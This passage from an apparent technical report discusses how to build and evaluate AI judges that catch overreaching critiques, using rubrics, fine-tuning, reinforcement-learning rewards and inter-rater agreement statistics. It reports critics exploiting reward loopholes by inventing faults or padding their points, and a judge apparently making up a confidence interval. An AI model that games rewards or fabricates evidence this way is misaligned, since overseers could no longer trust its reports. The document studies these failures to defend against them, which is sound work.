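Neither rubric measures overreach directly. Cooper and colleagues tell raters that strength depends on the critic's reasons, not the critic's confidence, so "X is wrong" and "X may not hold" get the same strength score if the reasons are the same. An exaggerated claim may lower the correctness score, but so may any other error. To detect overreach, a judge has to compare the damage the critic claims with the damage the critique does.

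### Aunt Dahlia, score by score

The opening example gave only the overall scores for two critiques of the Aunt Dahlia argument. Item 1 objects that the first premise, which reports her belief about Bertie, already contains an "ought". Item 2 objects that the second premise, that all her beliefs are true, is a moral claim in disguise. Both accept that the conclusion follows logically. The table gives all seven scores, along with Claude Opus 4's scores for item 1.

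| Score | Item 1, three experts | Item 1, Claude Opus 4 | Item 2, three experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centrality | 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Strength | 0, 0, 0.1 | 0.9 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Correctness | 0.2, 0, 0 | 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Clarity | 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0.9, 1, 1 |
| Dead weight | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Single issue | 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Overall | 0, 0, 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.95, 1, 1 |

On item 1, Claude Opus 4 agreed with the experts on everything except strength, correctness and the overall score, which depends on them. It was right about centrality, because a moral claim in the first premise would ruin the argument.

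Its reasoning about strength failed. It noted that the premise is "grammatically descriptive" because it describes a belief, which should have settled the matter. But it then said that the premise "smuggles in normative content" through what Aunt Dahlia believes. Under correctness, it checked only whether the belief contains an "ought", not whether the premise asserts one.

A judge can tell the two critiques apart by asking what someone who thinks that nobody has any moral obligations could accept. That person could accept that Aunt Dahlia holds this belief, but not that all her beliefs are true. The rubric did not make the model run a test like this. A judge would be more likely to run one if it first had to write down exactly what the disputed passage must mean for the criticism to be correct.

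The correctness scores also show how the experts applied the rubric. Item 1 contains one true statement, that the argument is valid, and one false statement. Counting the two equally would give a score of about 0.5, but the rubric weights errors by their importance to the critique, and here the false statement is the whole objection.

### Hard cases of interpretation

Some criticisms repeat what the author already knows. Cooper and colleagues call a point "priced in" if it is consistent with the position and would be obvious to anyone who might write that position. If an author recommends a policy because of one advantage, the reply that the policy could have downsides should probably get 0 for strength. The reply would have some force if the author had claimed that any policy with this advantage is worth pursuing.

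It is often hard to tell what an author has taken into account. One text in the dataset proposes that the state make every residential district match the country's ethnic proportions, if necessary by relocating households and compensating them. The critique objects that people have a right to choose where and with whom they live. Four raters gave it overall scores from 0.13 to 0.70, partly because they disagreed about whether the author had already considered this point. The offer of compensation suggests that the author knew relocation would burden households, but the text never explains why equality should outweigh free choice, so the critique seems at least partly fair. Similarly, repeating a limitation that a paper admits adds nothing if the paper has narrowed its conclusion to match, but the criticism is fair if the paper still draws the same sweeping conclusion.

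Raters may be tempted to fill in a better argument than a vague critic gave. Cooper and colleagues found that models sometimes make a correct point apparently by accident and then show that they did not understand it, so their rubric instructs raters to read both texts fairly literally. But a judge can be too literal. A human reviewer of one paper in Kim and colleagues' study complained that the text did not refer to several figures. GPT-5.4 rejected this because the text cites every figure. Both experts accepted it, because the reviewer meant that the paper did not discuss the figures properly. A judge can decide how generously to read a criticism by asking whether the author would know what to change. An author could act on the complaint about the figures, but not on a charge of ignoring "nuanced complexities".

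When the work is ambiguous, Cooper and colleagues judge a critique mainly by the plausible reading on which it does worst. A critique that refutes only one of two equally plausible readings gets a very low score. This protects authors from critics who choose the weakest reading, but it could also protect careless writing. A critic can still fairly say that a sentence has two meanings and ask the author to pick one.

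Background knowledge can also change a verdict. One text argues that selecting an embryo that will become a deaf child is morally similar to deafening a newborn. The critique appeals to person-affecting views, on which an act is bad only if it is bad for someone. The selected child would not otherwise have existed, so the selection arguably harms nobody. Many people find this persuasive, but philosophers have raised serious objections to such views. The raters tried to weigh the critique's initial appeal against these objections and did not always agree.

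In science, background knowledge often determines whether an oddity matters. A model critic objected to a battery paper that reported efficiencies above 100% without properly accounting for the uncertainty. GPT-5.4 judged this significant, but both experts dismissed it because values slightly over 100% are a well-known measurement artefact. Critics can also rely on mistaken background beliefs. *CoCoReviewBench* (2026) describes a reviewer who confidently claimed that a paper's theorems followed from "standard techniques" in specific earlier works. A judge should check such claims against the works the critic names.

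How much rigour to expect depends on what the work sets out to do. Cooper and colleagues give the example of someone who defends utilitarianism, the view that the right action is the one with the best total consequences. The theory's trouble with infinite amounts of good is a sensible objection to a general defence, but it is nearly irrelevant to one limited to finite cases. A single word can set such a limit. If a text says that perfect memory makes AI agents "potentially" dangerous, an example of a harmless agent with perfect memory refutes only the stronger claim that such agents must be dangerous.

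A critique also counts as somewhat weaker if a small change would save the position it attacks. Cooper and colleagues make an exception for proposed methods. A critic who finds a loophole in a safety technique should get a high score even if the loophole is easy to close, because someone might otherwise use the technique without closing it.

### Putting the questions to a judge

A judge can give a yes-or-no verdict or a rating on a scale. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) compares the two when a judge's output is used as a reward to train other models. Models trained on ratings did better, although the ratings were not consistently more accurate. Ratings were also more stable when the researchers repeated the question, but yes-or-no verdicts more often matched the judge's own explanation. Cooper and colleagues found scores between about 0.2 and 0.8 hard to assign precisely,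 and raters who differed by less than 0.3 in this range sometimes could not explain why. For overreach, a few labelled categories are probably more useful than a fine scale, because someone has to decide whether to pass each item on.

Defining the ends of a scale does not ensure that a model uses them properly. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*, an experiment from August 2026, used a version of Cooper and colleagues' short prompt to ask Qwen 3.6-27B for a single digit from 0 to 9. The prompt reserves the bottom score for critiques that pose no real problem or make no sense. On one test set, the untrained model gave an average of 0.72 to 58 model-written critiques that the experts had scored at 0.1 or lower. Some of these critiques were in the dataset because other judge models had overrated them, so the average probably exaggerates the problem.

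A judge can give its explanation before or after its verdict. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, judges that gave the verdict first generally trained better models, possibly because a weaker judge that explains first can make a mistake and then base its verdict on it. Claude Opus 4's analysis of Aunt Dahlia went wrong in this way. But a judge that gives its verdict first can't use the explanation to reach it, and these results are about training, so they don't settle which order is better for filtering criticisms.

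Comparing two critiques is often easier than scoring one, but it can't identify overreach, because both critiques may go too far. When a model judges many items in one conversation, its earlier judgments can also affect later ones. Some reviews of a paper on a silicon light source contained comments that seemed to belong to another paper. After GPT-5.4 noticed this, it also dismissed comments from the same reviewer that were about the light source. Kim and colleagues suggest judging each item independently or resetting the judge between items, though separate runs would require rereading the paper each time.

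What the judge sees also matters. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026), the judge saw the text, one critique and a condensed version of the seven-score rubric. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) describes adding expert-rated critiques of the same text, and reports that this produces fairly accurate ratings. The judge should not see who wrote a critique, which Cooper and colleagues also hide from their human raters.

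The judge also needs the version of the work that the critic read, because a later version may have fixed the faults the critic pointed out. *ML Researchers Support Openness in Peer Review* (2025) includes a prompt that deals with this problem. If a reviewer says an experiment is missing and the authors reply that they have added it, the reviewer was right about the original. In a refinement loop, a judge that saw only the revised text could mistake a criticism that led to a fix for an invented one.

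According to the same prompt, the paper should contain excerpts that prove a reviewer's statement wrong. Requiring the judge to quote them would also expose some of the evidence it makes up. GPT-5.4 upheld one criticism of an air-quality paper partly because of a confidence interval whose lower bound was above its upper bound. Both experts rejected the criticism, and Kim and colleagues suspect that the judge made up the interval. When a criticism correctly identifies an omission, the judge has nothing to quote and can only report where it looked. A quotation may also answer only part of a criticism, so the judge still has to avoid the partial-evidence trap.

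### A sample rubric for overreach

The draft rubric below combines these ideas. Anyone who uses it should first test it against human raters. The judge answers the questions in order and stops at the first one that gives a verdict.

| Question | Verdict |
|---|---|
| What does the item say is wrong, how serious does it say this is, and what change does it ask for? | **Unclear** if the author could not tell what to change; return it to the critic |
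| Is the fault there, in the version the critic read? Check each claim and quote the passage that settles it. For an omission, search the whole work. | **Overreaching (invented)** if it is not there; return the item to the critic if the fault is real but the explanation is wrong |
| Does the item concern something the work claims, sets out to do or needs in order to be understood? | **Overreaching (out of scope)** if not |
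| Does the work already admit the point and limit its conclusions to match? | **Overreaching (already conceded)** if so |
| What is the least the author would have to change: nothing, some wording, the limits of a claim or a main conclusion? | **Overreaching (inflated)** if the critic alleges or demands clearly more; otherwise **fair**, and minor if only wording has to change |

An inflated item may still contain a real fault, so the judge should pass on the smaller request where there is one.

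When applied correctly, the rubric gives the right answers on the five criticisms of the Aunt Dahlia argument. Item 1 is invented, because the first premise does not make the moral claim that the criticism attributes to it. Item 2 is fair, because the author would have to give up a main conclusion. The demand for a general theory of obligation is out of scope, and the remark about "clearly" is fair and minor. The complaint that nobody can assess the argument without knowing who Bertie and Madeline are is inflated, because the author would not have to change anything.

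## Building the judge by prompting, fine-tuning or reinforcement learning

You can build a judge by putting a rubric into the prompt of an existing model. Training can improve the judge further. Fine-tuning trains the model to give scores similar to those experts gave the same critiques. In reinforcement learning, the model writes many answers, a program gives each one a reward, and training makes the kinds of answer that earned high rewards more common. The three methods need very different numbers of human labels.

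### Prompting

Asking a model directly whether a critique is right can work badly. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) hand-labelled 49 model-written critiques, each comparing two answers to the same question. When asked whether each critique was correct, Gemini 2.5 Pro was right about 36 of them, GPT-5 mini about 24 and GPT-4o mini about 13. The researchers then had the models measure how far each critique's main points overlapped with those in a human critique of the same answers. With this method, the models were right about 45, 42 and 36 critiques respectively. The sample is small and the models are old, but comparing a critique with a human one seems much easier than judging it on its own.

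Human critiques aren't available for every new piece of work, but a few expert scores are easier to get. Cooper and colleagues add rated critiques to the judge's prompt, three in their example, which show how strict the experts are and which parts of the text they consider important. They also found that examples made models reason more thoroughly and avoid some mistakes like the Aunt Dahlia one, whereas using a "reasoning" version of a model usually didn't help. Their experts took about 5 to 15 minutes to rate a critique of a short text, so rating three examples takes about 15 to 45 minutes for each new text. That is reasonable if a critic will produce dozens of criticisms of the text, but not if it will produce only two.

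A judge may also give the same critique a different score on each run. Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025) report in *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* that such ratings are unstable and bunch near the top of the scale, which produces many ties. Averaging several runs makes the score steadier, but it takes several times the compute and can't remove a mistake that the model makes every time.

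Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, give an example from NVIDIA's system for olympiad proofs. Three versions of one model each judged 300 proofs eight times. One proof got full marks in all 24 judgments, although a counterexample refutes its conclusion. The system's error rates also depended on how many favourable judgments it required. When it required all 16 judgments from two of the versions to be favourable, it accepted 1.1% of the incorrect proofs and rejected 81.3% of the correct ones. When 14 were enough, it accepted 17.0% of the incorrect proofs and rejected 59.4% of the correct ones. These rates are approximate because a jury of three models from other companies decided which proofs were correct.

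Developers often improve a prompt by running the judge on labelled items, studying its mistakes and adding rules, but the new rules may fit only those items. Chen, Judicke and colleagues (2026), in *From Tool to Teammate*, measured this effect with a model that labelled tutoring conversations, for instance by whether a student wanted to understand or only wanted the answer. Two human coders labelled 80 conversations. Three AI coding agents then each revised the prompt over about ten rounds, for less than $10 per agent. The prompts reached a kappa of 0.91 to 0.93 on the conversations used for tuning, but the best agent's prompt reached 0.78 on conversations kept out of the tuning. The human coders' kappa was 0.89 overall and 0.78 on only one of the three kinds of label, although the researchers say the best agent matched the agreement between the coders.

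Revising a prompt further did not always help. Three further versions of one prompt lowered its kappa from 0.93 to 0.91. In an earlier experiment, the written definitions alone gave a kappa of 0.77, and 21 rounds of revision raised it to only 0.78. One rule added during those rounds treated any request containing "prove" as a wish to understand, so the model put "prove 2+2=4 for me" in that group.

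The most useful result may have been that the human coders had consistently counted "I don't know" as a sign that a student was still engaged, although their instructions did not mention it. People who rate critiques probably have unwritten rules too, for example about how much pedantry to forgive, and studying their disagreements with a judge could reveal these rules.

### Fine-tuning on expert scores

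*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*, the August 2026 experiment, fine-tuned Qwen 3.6-27B on scores from Cooper and colleagues' dataset. The experts who scored the critiques had seldom written down their reasons, so the researchers asked the judge for a single digit from 0 to 9 with no reasoning.

Before a language model writes a digit, it assigns a probability to each possible one. The researchers averaged the digits, weighted by these probabilities, to get the rating. For instance, if the model gives the digit 2 a probability of 60% and the digit 7 a probability of 40%, the rating is 4. This method gives the same rating every time and needs only one pass through the model.

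If trained on the average alone, the model could reach a middling rating by splitting its probability between "worthless" and "excellent". To prevent this, the researchers gave it a target for all ten digits, a Gaussian (bell-shaped) curve around the expert's score. If the expert's score on the digit scale is y, the target probability q(k) of digit k is proportional to exp(−(k − y)²/2σ²), where σ sets the width of the curve. Training minimises the cross-entropy, −Σ q(k) log p(k), which is lowest when the model's probabilities p match the target. A near miss is therefore penalised much less than a distant one, which makes sense because the experts' own scores are imprecise.

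Leaving out the reasoning raised the untrained Qwen model's ranking error only slightly, from 0.100 to 0.108. Ranking error is roughly how often a judge puts two critiques of the same text in the wrong order, with worse mistakes counting for more. Claude Opus 4.8's error rose more, from 0.050 to 0.065. A stronger model may therefore judge less well than it could when it answers with only a single digit.

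The researchers split the data into training and test sets in five ways, and the trained judge beat the untrained one on all five test sets. It closed about half the gap to Claude Opus 4.8 and often matched Claude Sonnet 4.5, although both Claude models reasoned at length and the researchers averaged three attempts from each. These runs went through the training data three times, which turned out to be too few. On the only split where the researchers tried longer training, the error was 0.111 before training, 0.076 after three passes and 0.053 after twelve. The longer run also used fewer critiques, 262 instead of 343, because the researchers set some aside for validation.

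Training improved the judge mostly on bad critiques. One test set contained 100 critiques that an expert had scored at 0.1 or lower. The untrained judge scored 29% of the 58 model-written ones and 10% of the 42 human-written ones at 0.9 or above. The trained judge scored none of them that high. A judge that overrates bad model-written critiques is poorly suited to catching overreach, since the critiques it has to check usually come from a model.

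The researchers suggest two explanations. The untrained judge may have treated features of model prose, such as fluency and confidence, as signs of quality. The result may also reflect how the dataset was built, since it includes critiques chosen because other judge models had overrated them. They consider this selection fairly weak, since nobody chose the critiques to fool Qwen in particular.

The judge was tested on paraphrased critiques to find out whether it had merely learned the style of the training data. The trained judge kept its advantage, which rules out memorised wording as the explanation. Paraphrasing also hardly changed the scores, even before training, so word choice alone probably did not cause the overrating. But a paraphrase can keep other superficial features, such as a confident tone or a familiar kind of objection, and the judge may still rely on those.

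The dataset allows another shortcut. Cooper and colleagues warn that most of its model-written critiques are weak, while almost all of the long ones they wrote themselves are strong. A judge could therefore score well by learning to mark down anything that sounds like a model wrote it. Testing the judge on good model-written critiques would show whether it marks those down too.

The results were less clear for critiques translated into Mandarin. The trained judge did worse than the untrained one on two of the five splits, though the longer training cut the error from 0.098 to 0.055 on the one split where the researchers tried it.

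*JudgeLRM* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2025) found that fine-tuned judges often fall short in areas that require complex reasoning. The conceptual judge is evidence that fine-tuning can still help a good deal in one such area. But it returns only a number, so the author can't see why it rejected a criticism. That number measures a critique's overall quality, so a judge of overreach would need different training labels, marking whether each item overreaches.

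### Rewarding a critic for real faults

Reinforcement learning can train the critic along with the judge. Shao and colleagues did this for DeepSeekMath-V2, starting with 17,503 problems from mathematics competitions. A model wrote proofs, and mathematicians scored a sample of them as 1 (complete and rigorous), 0.5 (sound overall, with minor errors or omissions) or 0 (fundamentally flawed).

The critic read a proof, listed its faults and gave it a score. At first, the critic's reward was 1 minus the difference between its score and the experts' score, if it used the required format. As described earlier, this meant a critic could invent faults in a flawed proof and still earn the full reward. Inventing a fault in a correct proof usually reduced the reward, because it led the critic to give too low a score.

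To close the loophole, the mathematicians graded the critic's written analyses, and Shao and colleagues trained a judge, their meta-verifier, to predict these grades. The judge first checks whether the proof contains what the critic says it does. It then decides whether each alleged fault is real and accurately explained. It gives a grade of 0 if every alleged fault is unfounded and 0.5 if only some are. If all of them are real, it also checks the critic's wording and whether the faults justify the score, and gives 0.5 if either is wrong and 1 otherwise.

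The instructions tell the judge to accept an analysis that reports no faults, even if the proof contains obvious errors. This sounds like a mistake, but the judge's only task is to detect unfounded criticism, and the reward for an accurate score already penalises a critic that misses errors. The new reward multiplies the two numbers. This is how it works for a proof that the experts scored 0:

| What the critic does | Accuracy of score | Judge's grade | Reward |
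|---|---|---|---|
| Gives 0 and reports only real faults, accurately | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Gives 0 and reports one real and one invented fault | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Gives 0 and reports only invented faults | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Gives 1 and reports no faults | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Because of the multiplication, the critic can't make up for invented faults with an accurate score, or for a wrong score with careful language. The rise in the judge's average grade from 0.85 to 0.96 was partly to be expected, since the critic was trained to earn that grade. The judge's own reward depended only on its format and on matching the experts' grades, not on whether its reasons for those grades were sound.

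The judge later replaced human labels. For each new proof, the critic wrote several analyses. If an analysis reported a fault, the judge assessed it several times, and the analysis counted as valid if most assessments confirmed it. The proof received the lowest score any analysis gave it, provided enough of the analyses giving that score were valid. If the judge confirmed no fault, the proof received a 1. Unclear cases went to experts or were dropped from the dataset. This process did all the labelling in the last two rounds of training, and Shao and colleagues report that its labels agreed well with expert judgment.

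Others have adopted parts of the method. *OmniVerifier-M1* (2026) uses a similar reward for a critic of images, which has to explain each rejection to a separate judge. Moshkov and colleagues largely copied DeepSeek's reward for training an author model, but left out the part in which the author model criticises its own proof and earns reward if the criticism is accurate. Their system still reached the gold-medal threshold at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, so that part does not seem essential.

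### Matching alleged errors to expert ones

DeepSeek's judge has to decide by itself whether a fault is real. *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) made the task easier by giving the judge an expert's list of errors. Experts read 888 university-level proofs written by models and marked the first error that ruins the proof, along with any smaller, repairable errors before it. A criticism matches a listed error if it points to the same step, gives essentially the same reason and is supported by the text of the proof. With this list, the judge agreed with human experts 96.7% of the time.

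One of the proofs is meant to show that a circle has the shortest perimeter of all curves that enclose a given area. Its fatal error is the assumption in step 9 that a shortest curve exists. Step 5 has a smaller error in the sign of a quantity. A critic that finds both errors and raises no significant false alarms scores 1. One that finds only the fatal error can score 0.75, and one that finds only the smaller error scores 0.5. A critic that calls the proof correct scores 0.

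The lowest grade for a correct rejection is 0.5, so a critic that rejects a flawed proof for invented reasons keeps half its reward, whereas DeepSeek's formula would give it nothing. The method also relies on the experts to have found everything that matters. A critic that notices a real error before the fatal one loses reward if the experts overlooked that earlier error.

Kong, Wu and colleagues trained a critic with this reward and about 2,000 expert annotations, then tested it on 94 held-out proofs. The second and third rows of the table use different rewards, and each later row adds one more change.

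| Version of the critic | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 76.1% | 51.6% |
| Reward for the verdict only | 65.5% | 67.3% |
| Reward for the verdict and the reasons | 66.1% | 72.1% |
| More expert annotations | 56.8% | 79.8% |
| Repaired proofs added as valid examples | 81.4% | 77.0% |
| Eight runs, all of which must accept | 79.4% | 85.0% |

Rewarding good reasons improved both rates slightly, but on 94 proofs the difference is very few cases. The table also covers only verdicts, so it does not show how many faults the critic still invented.

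The balance of the training data had a much larger effect. The experts had mostly annotated difficult proofs with errors in them, and a critic trained on these rejected over 40% of the valid proofs. After the researchers had models repair about 1,200 of the faulty proofs and added the results as valid examples, the critic rejected fewer than 20%. A judge trained mostly on overreaching criticisms could become biased in the same way and dismiss fair ones.

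Untrained critics can also be too strict. GPT-5.5, at its highest reasoning setting, wrongly rejected 95 valid proofs, 94 of them because it treated conventional omissions, equivalent formulations or harmless notation as real errors. Its score on invalid proofs fell from 73.3 to 55.1 when its reasons, not just its verdict, had to match the experts'.

### Precision and recall as a reward

Outside mathematics, researchers have compared a model's critique with a person's critique of the same work. Here, precision (P) is the share of the model's points that the person also made, and recall (R) is again the share of the person's points that the model found. Researchers usually combine them into F1 = 2PR/(P + R), which is high only if both are high.

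Wang and colleagues used this measure to train critics that choose the better of two answers. Such a critic has an even chance of choosing correctly by guessing, so a correct choice says little about its reasons. Gemini 2.5 Pro's critiques were flawed in 26% of the cases where it chose correctly, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's in 34%. The new reward gave the critic a bonus if its choice was right and its main points had an F1 above 0.5 when compared with the human ones. On average over seven tests, the bonus raised the share of correct choices from 61.6% to 63.4%. (The paper gives the second average as 64.8%, which does not match its individual results.)

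When the researchers rewarded recall alone, the critic learned to make too many points, since each one might match something the person had written. Its reward rose while its performance on other tests fell. Rewarding F1 discouraged this, but after long training the critic began to repeat the same points, so the program that compared critiques had to check for repetition first.

A newer method, *EnGRICH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), learns from 12,000 human critiques to list the key points a good critique should cover, then writes these lists for another 48,000 examples that have no human critique. A judge marks each key point as matched, missing or misstated. If m, u and e are the numbers of each, precision is m/(m + e) and recall is m/(m + u + e).

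This version of precision does not count anything in a critique beyond the key points. Suppose there are four key points, and a critique covers three correctly, leaves out the fourth and adds five invented faults. Its precision is 3/3 and its F1 is 0.86. By the ordinary definition, its precision would be 3/8 and its F1 0.5. The method may train good critics in other ways, but this part of its reward does not penalize invented faults.

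The ordinary definition has the opposite weakness, because it penalises every point that the human critic did not think of. In Kim and colleagues' study, most of the machine criticisms that matched nothing in the human reviews were correct, yet a reward based on precision would discourage them all. Overlap with a human critique is therefore a better guide to whether a critic found the main problems than to whether its other points overreach.

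If experts have labelled every item, the reward can use the labels directly. *LeanPRM* (2026) does this for the steps of a proof. When the proof contains an error, the main part of the critic's reward is the share of sound steps that it marks as sound, multiplied by the share of faulty steps that it marks as faulty. In a proof with eight sound steps and two faulty ones, a critic that flags every step or none scores 0. A critic that flags both faulty steps and one sound step scores 7/8. For a judge of critiques, the same formula would multiply the clearance rate by the catch rate.

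A developer who considers one kind of error worse than the other can also change the reward weights. In *Towards Better RL Training Data Utilization via Second-Order Rollout* (2026), a critic of mathematical solutions earned 0.8 for recognising a wrong solution and 0.6 for recognising a correct one. The unequal rewards encouraged it to call a solution wrong when uncertain, and its precision rose and recall fell.

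### The cost in human labels

| Method | Human labels used |
|---|---|
| Prompt with rated examples | About three rated critiques for each new text |
| Tuned prompt (tutoring conversations) | 80 conversations, labelled by two people |
| Fine-tuned conceptual judge | 262 or 343 rated critiques, depending on the run |
| Critic for university-level proofs | About 2,000 expert annotations |
| *EnGRICH* | 12,000 human critiques and 48,000 examples with only a preferred answer |

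These labels take very different amounts of work. At 5 to 15 minutes each, rating 343 critiques would take 29 to 86 hours. Finding the first fatal error in a university-level proof requires someone with advanced training in mathematics, while the 12,000 critiques in *EnGRICH* came from an existing public collection. The figures also leave out most of the labels needed for testing. A team with no labels could start by rating a few hundred items, using some to choose a prompt and keeping the rest for the test. It could then try fine-tuning on the items used to choose the prompt, without collecting more labels.

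Some judges learn without new human labels. In *J1* (2026), Whitehouse and colleagues trained a judge of model answers by reinforcement learning on synthetic data alone, and it beat much larger models on some tests. Moshkov and colleagues fine-tuned one version of NVIDIA's model on 414,890 examples from a synthetic-data pipeline, including 52,016 that showed a judge assessing critiques.

Their results at the 2026 olympiad show a risk of relying on models for the labels. The system's own critics and the separate jury of models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic both estimated that its proofs would earn about 32 points. The official graders gave them 30, because two of the proofs deserved less credit than the models had given. Moshkov and colleagues attribute the difference to a blind spot that the models share. The mistake was found only because people graded the proofs, and more labels from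 models would probably have repeated it.

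## Collecting human ratings and measuring the judge against them

People need to check a model's judgments of critiques, just as they needed to check NVIDIA's olympiad proofs. But people also misread critiques and disagree about them, so a comparison between a judge and human raters can be no more reliable than the ratings. The choice of statistic also matters, because a judge scores high on some common ones even if it never catches a critique that goes too far.

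### How the raters work

Cooper and colleagues have each rater score a critique alone, without seeing the other raters' scores or the critique's source. Hiding the source works only partly, because raters can often tell that a model wrote the text. When two raters give very different scores, they discuss the critique. A rater who has overlooked something, such as another possible reading of the text, may then add a second rating and explain the change. The first rating stays in the dataset, because only ratings made before discussion show how far the raters agree independently.

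Most of the ratings come from Emery Cooper, who scored 946 of the 951 critiques in the 2025 version. Nobody else scored more than 211, so a judge that matches the dataset is mostly matching her. She also compared her scores with those of the strongest model judges and looked again at the biggest differences. This catches slips, but a rater who rechecks only the items where a model disagrees will correct the mistakes that lower the model's score and leave the ones that raise it. The first ratings are useful here too, because researchers can test a model against them instead of the revised ones.

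Kim and colleagues had more raters, 45 scientists who worked in the subfields of the papers they judged, but the scientists had no training session or practice items. They also knew which criticisms came from models, because the rating sheet distinguished human reviewers from AI ones. A second scientist independently rated every item for 27 of the 82 papers, which produced 908 items with two sets of ratings.

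Even a specialist may not know enough to rate every item. One scientist accepted three criticisms of a paper while noting "I am not an expert in this analysis procedure", and accepted a fourth with a similar remark. Under the rubric, raters were supposed to reject anything they doubted, but a "cannot tell" option would have kept these guesses out of the reference ratings.

### Fifty-two critiques and up to eight hours of discussion

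To measure how much careful raters agree, Cooper and colleagues chose 52 critiques of 19 texts at random from their dataset. Four people scored all of them, a fifth scored the first 43, and a sixth scored the first 23. The raters then spent seven to eight hours across two meetings discussing their differences, and discussed them further in writing. They were to change a rating only because of an argument about the critique, not because others disagreed.

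The researchers measured the distance between two sets of ratings on a scale where 0 means identical. Half of the distance is the gap in the overall score, and the other half is a weighted average of the gaps in the remaining scores, with strength and centrality multiplied together. On the critiques that everyone had rated, the raters' scores were 0.064 to 0.149 away from the final average before discussion and 0.044 to 0.065 away after it. GPT-5, the best model at the time, was 0.153 away, barely further than the furthest human rater before discussion.

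That comparison favours the human raters, because their ratings counted towards the final average and GPT-5's did not. But on the larger set of 209 critiques that both Cooper and a second expert, Caspar Oesterheld, had scored, Oesterheld's ratings were still closer to Cooper's first ratings (0.139 away) than GPT-5's were (0.208 away).

Rechecking one's own work helped almost as much as discussion. Cooper's first ratings of the 52 critiques differed from the final average by a mean of 0.123. After she rechecked most of them, but before she saw anyone else's ratings, the difference fell to 0.077. She could consult the model judges' scores while rechecking, but felt that they helped much less than looking again. A team with only one rater could have that person rate part of the sample twice.

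Most large disagreements came from different readings of the text or the critique, or different views on how much detail a critique needs to refute anything. Large gaps in the correctness score often came from bad estimates of how much of a critique was true, and raters settled them easily. Raters could agree on how strong a critique was while holding opposite views on whether its conclusion was right. This supports the dataset's premise that people can grade arguments about a question even when they can't agree on the answer.

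Discussion brought nearly all the large disagreements down to 0.3 or less, but three remained. In one, each side still found the other's reading implausible. Another, over the critique about relocating households, was about whether the author had already accounted for the right to choose one's neighbours.

The third shows a disagreement that more discussion probably wouldn't resolve. The text claims that poverty doesn't make people less free, because only interference by others can do that. The critique compares a person born without legs with one whose government removes them at birth. Both live under the same constraint, so according to the critique it is odd to call only the second person unfree to walk. Three raters gave this critique overall scores of 0.70, 0.70 and 0.78, and Cooper gave it 0.35. Whether the example succeeds depends on the reader's intuitions, which the rubric can't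 settle. Averaging the four scores would hide this disagreement, so it is better to keep them all and not count either a high or a low score from the judge as an error.

### Raw agreement, Cohen's kappa and Gwet's AC1

Suppose an expert finds that 10 of 100 critique items overreach. One judge also flags 10 items, but only five of them are among the expert's 10. Another judge flags nothing.

| | Judge that flags 10 items | Judge that flags nothing |
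|---|---|---|
| Both call the item fair | 85 | 90 |
| Only the judge flags it | 5 | 0 |
| Only the expert flags it | 5 | 10 |
| Both flag it | 5 | 0 |
| Raw agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.44 | 0 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Catch rate | 50% | 0% |
| Clearance rate | 94% | 100% |

Raw agreement is the share of items on which the judge and the human rater give the same verdict. Like overall accuracy, it is not very informative when overreach is rare, and it doesn't distinguish between these two judges.

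Cohen's kappa subtracts the agreement that two raters would reach by guessing with their usual frequencies. If P is the raw agreement and C is the agreement expected by chance, then

kappa = (P − C) / (1 − C)

The expert and the judge that flags 10 items both call 90% of the items fair. They would agree by chance on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82 of the items, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44. For the judge that flags nothing, chance agreement is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.90, which equals the raw agreement, so kappa is 0.

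Gwet's AC1 uses the same formula with a different estimate of chance agreement, C. With two possible verdicts, C = 2q(1 − q), where q is the share of "fair" verdicts averaged over both raters. For the judge that flags 10 items, q is 0.90, C is 0.18 and AC1 is 0.88. For the judge that flags nothing, q is 0.95, C is 0.095 and AC1 is 0.89.

Kappa can be very low even when two raters give the same verdict on almost everything, if one verdict is much more common than the other. Researchers use AC1 to avoid this problem, and Kim and colleagues choose it as their main measure for that reason. AC1 is reasonable for describing how often two experts differ, but poor for testing a judge whose job is to find the uncommon items, since here it is slightly higher for the judge that finds none. Kappa is better for testing such a judge, but it combines both kinds of error into one number and can change a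 lot with a few verdicts when overreach is rare. The four counts at the top of the table are the most useful figures to publish, because readers can calculate all the others from them.

### What 87.9% agreement means

Kim and colleagues had three models judge the 908 items that two experts had rated. Claude Opus 4.7 agreed with the first expert about whether a criticism was correct on 87.9% of the items, GPT-5.4 on 82.0%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 81.5%. The two experts agreed with each other on 85.8%. The researchers treat agreement between experts as a ceiling for the models, and cite these results to justify using a model as the judge in their automated benchmark.

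A judge that is more accurate than the experts can agree with them more often than they agree with each other. If two experts each make random mistakes on 10% of the items, they agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of them, while a perfect judge would agree with either expert on 90%. A judge can also exceed the experts' agreement by always giving the most common answer.

The experts' kappa suggests how well that second approach would work. It was only 0.28, so the chance agreement C must satisfy

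0.28 = (0.858 − C) / (1 − C), which gives C = (0.858 − 0.28) / 0.72 ≈ 0.80

If both experts marked the same share p of the items as correct, then

p² + (1 − p)² ≈ 0.80, which gives p ≈ 0.89

So a judge that marked every criticism as correct, without reading any of them, would agree with an expert about 89% of the time.

The counts in the paper's appendix confirm this. Both experts accepted 743 of the 908 items, both rejected 36, and they disagreed on 129. On average, an expert accepted (2 × 743 + 129) / (2 × 908) = 88.9% of the items.

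| Judge | Agreement on correctness, averaged over both experts | Right on the 779 items where the experts agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Always answers "correct" | 88.9% | 743 (95%) |
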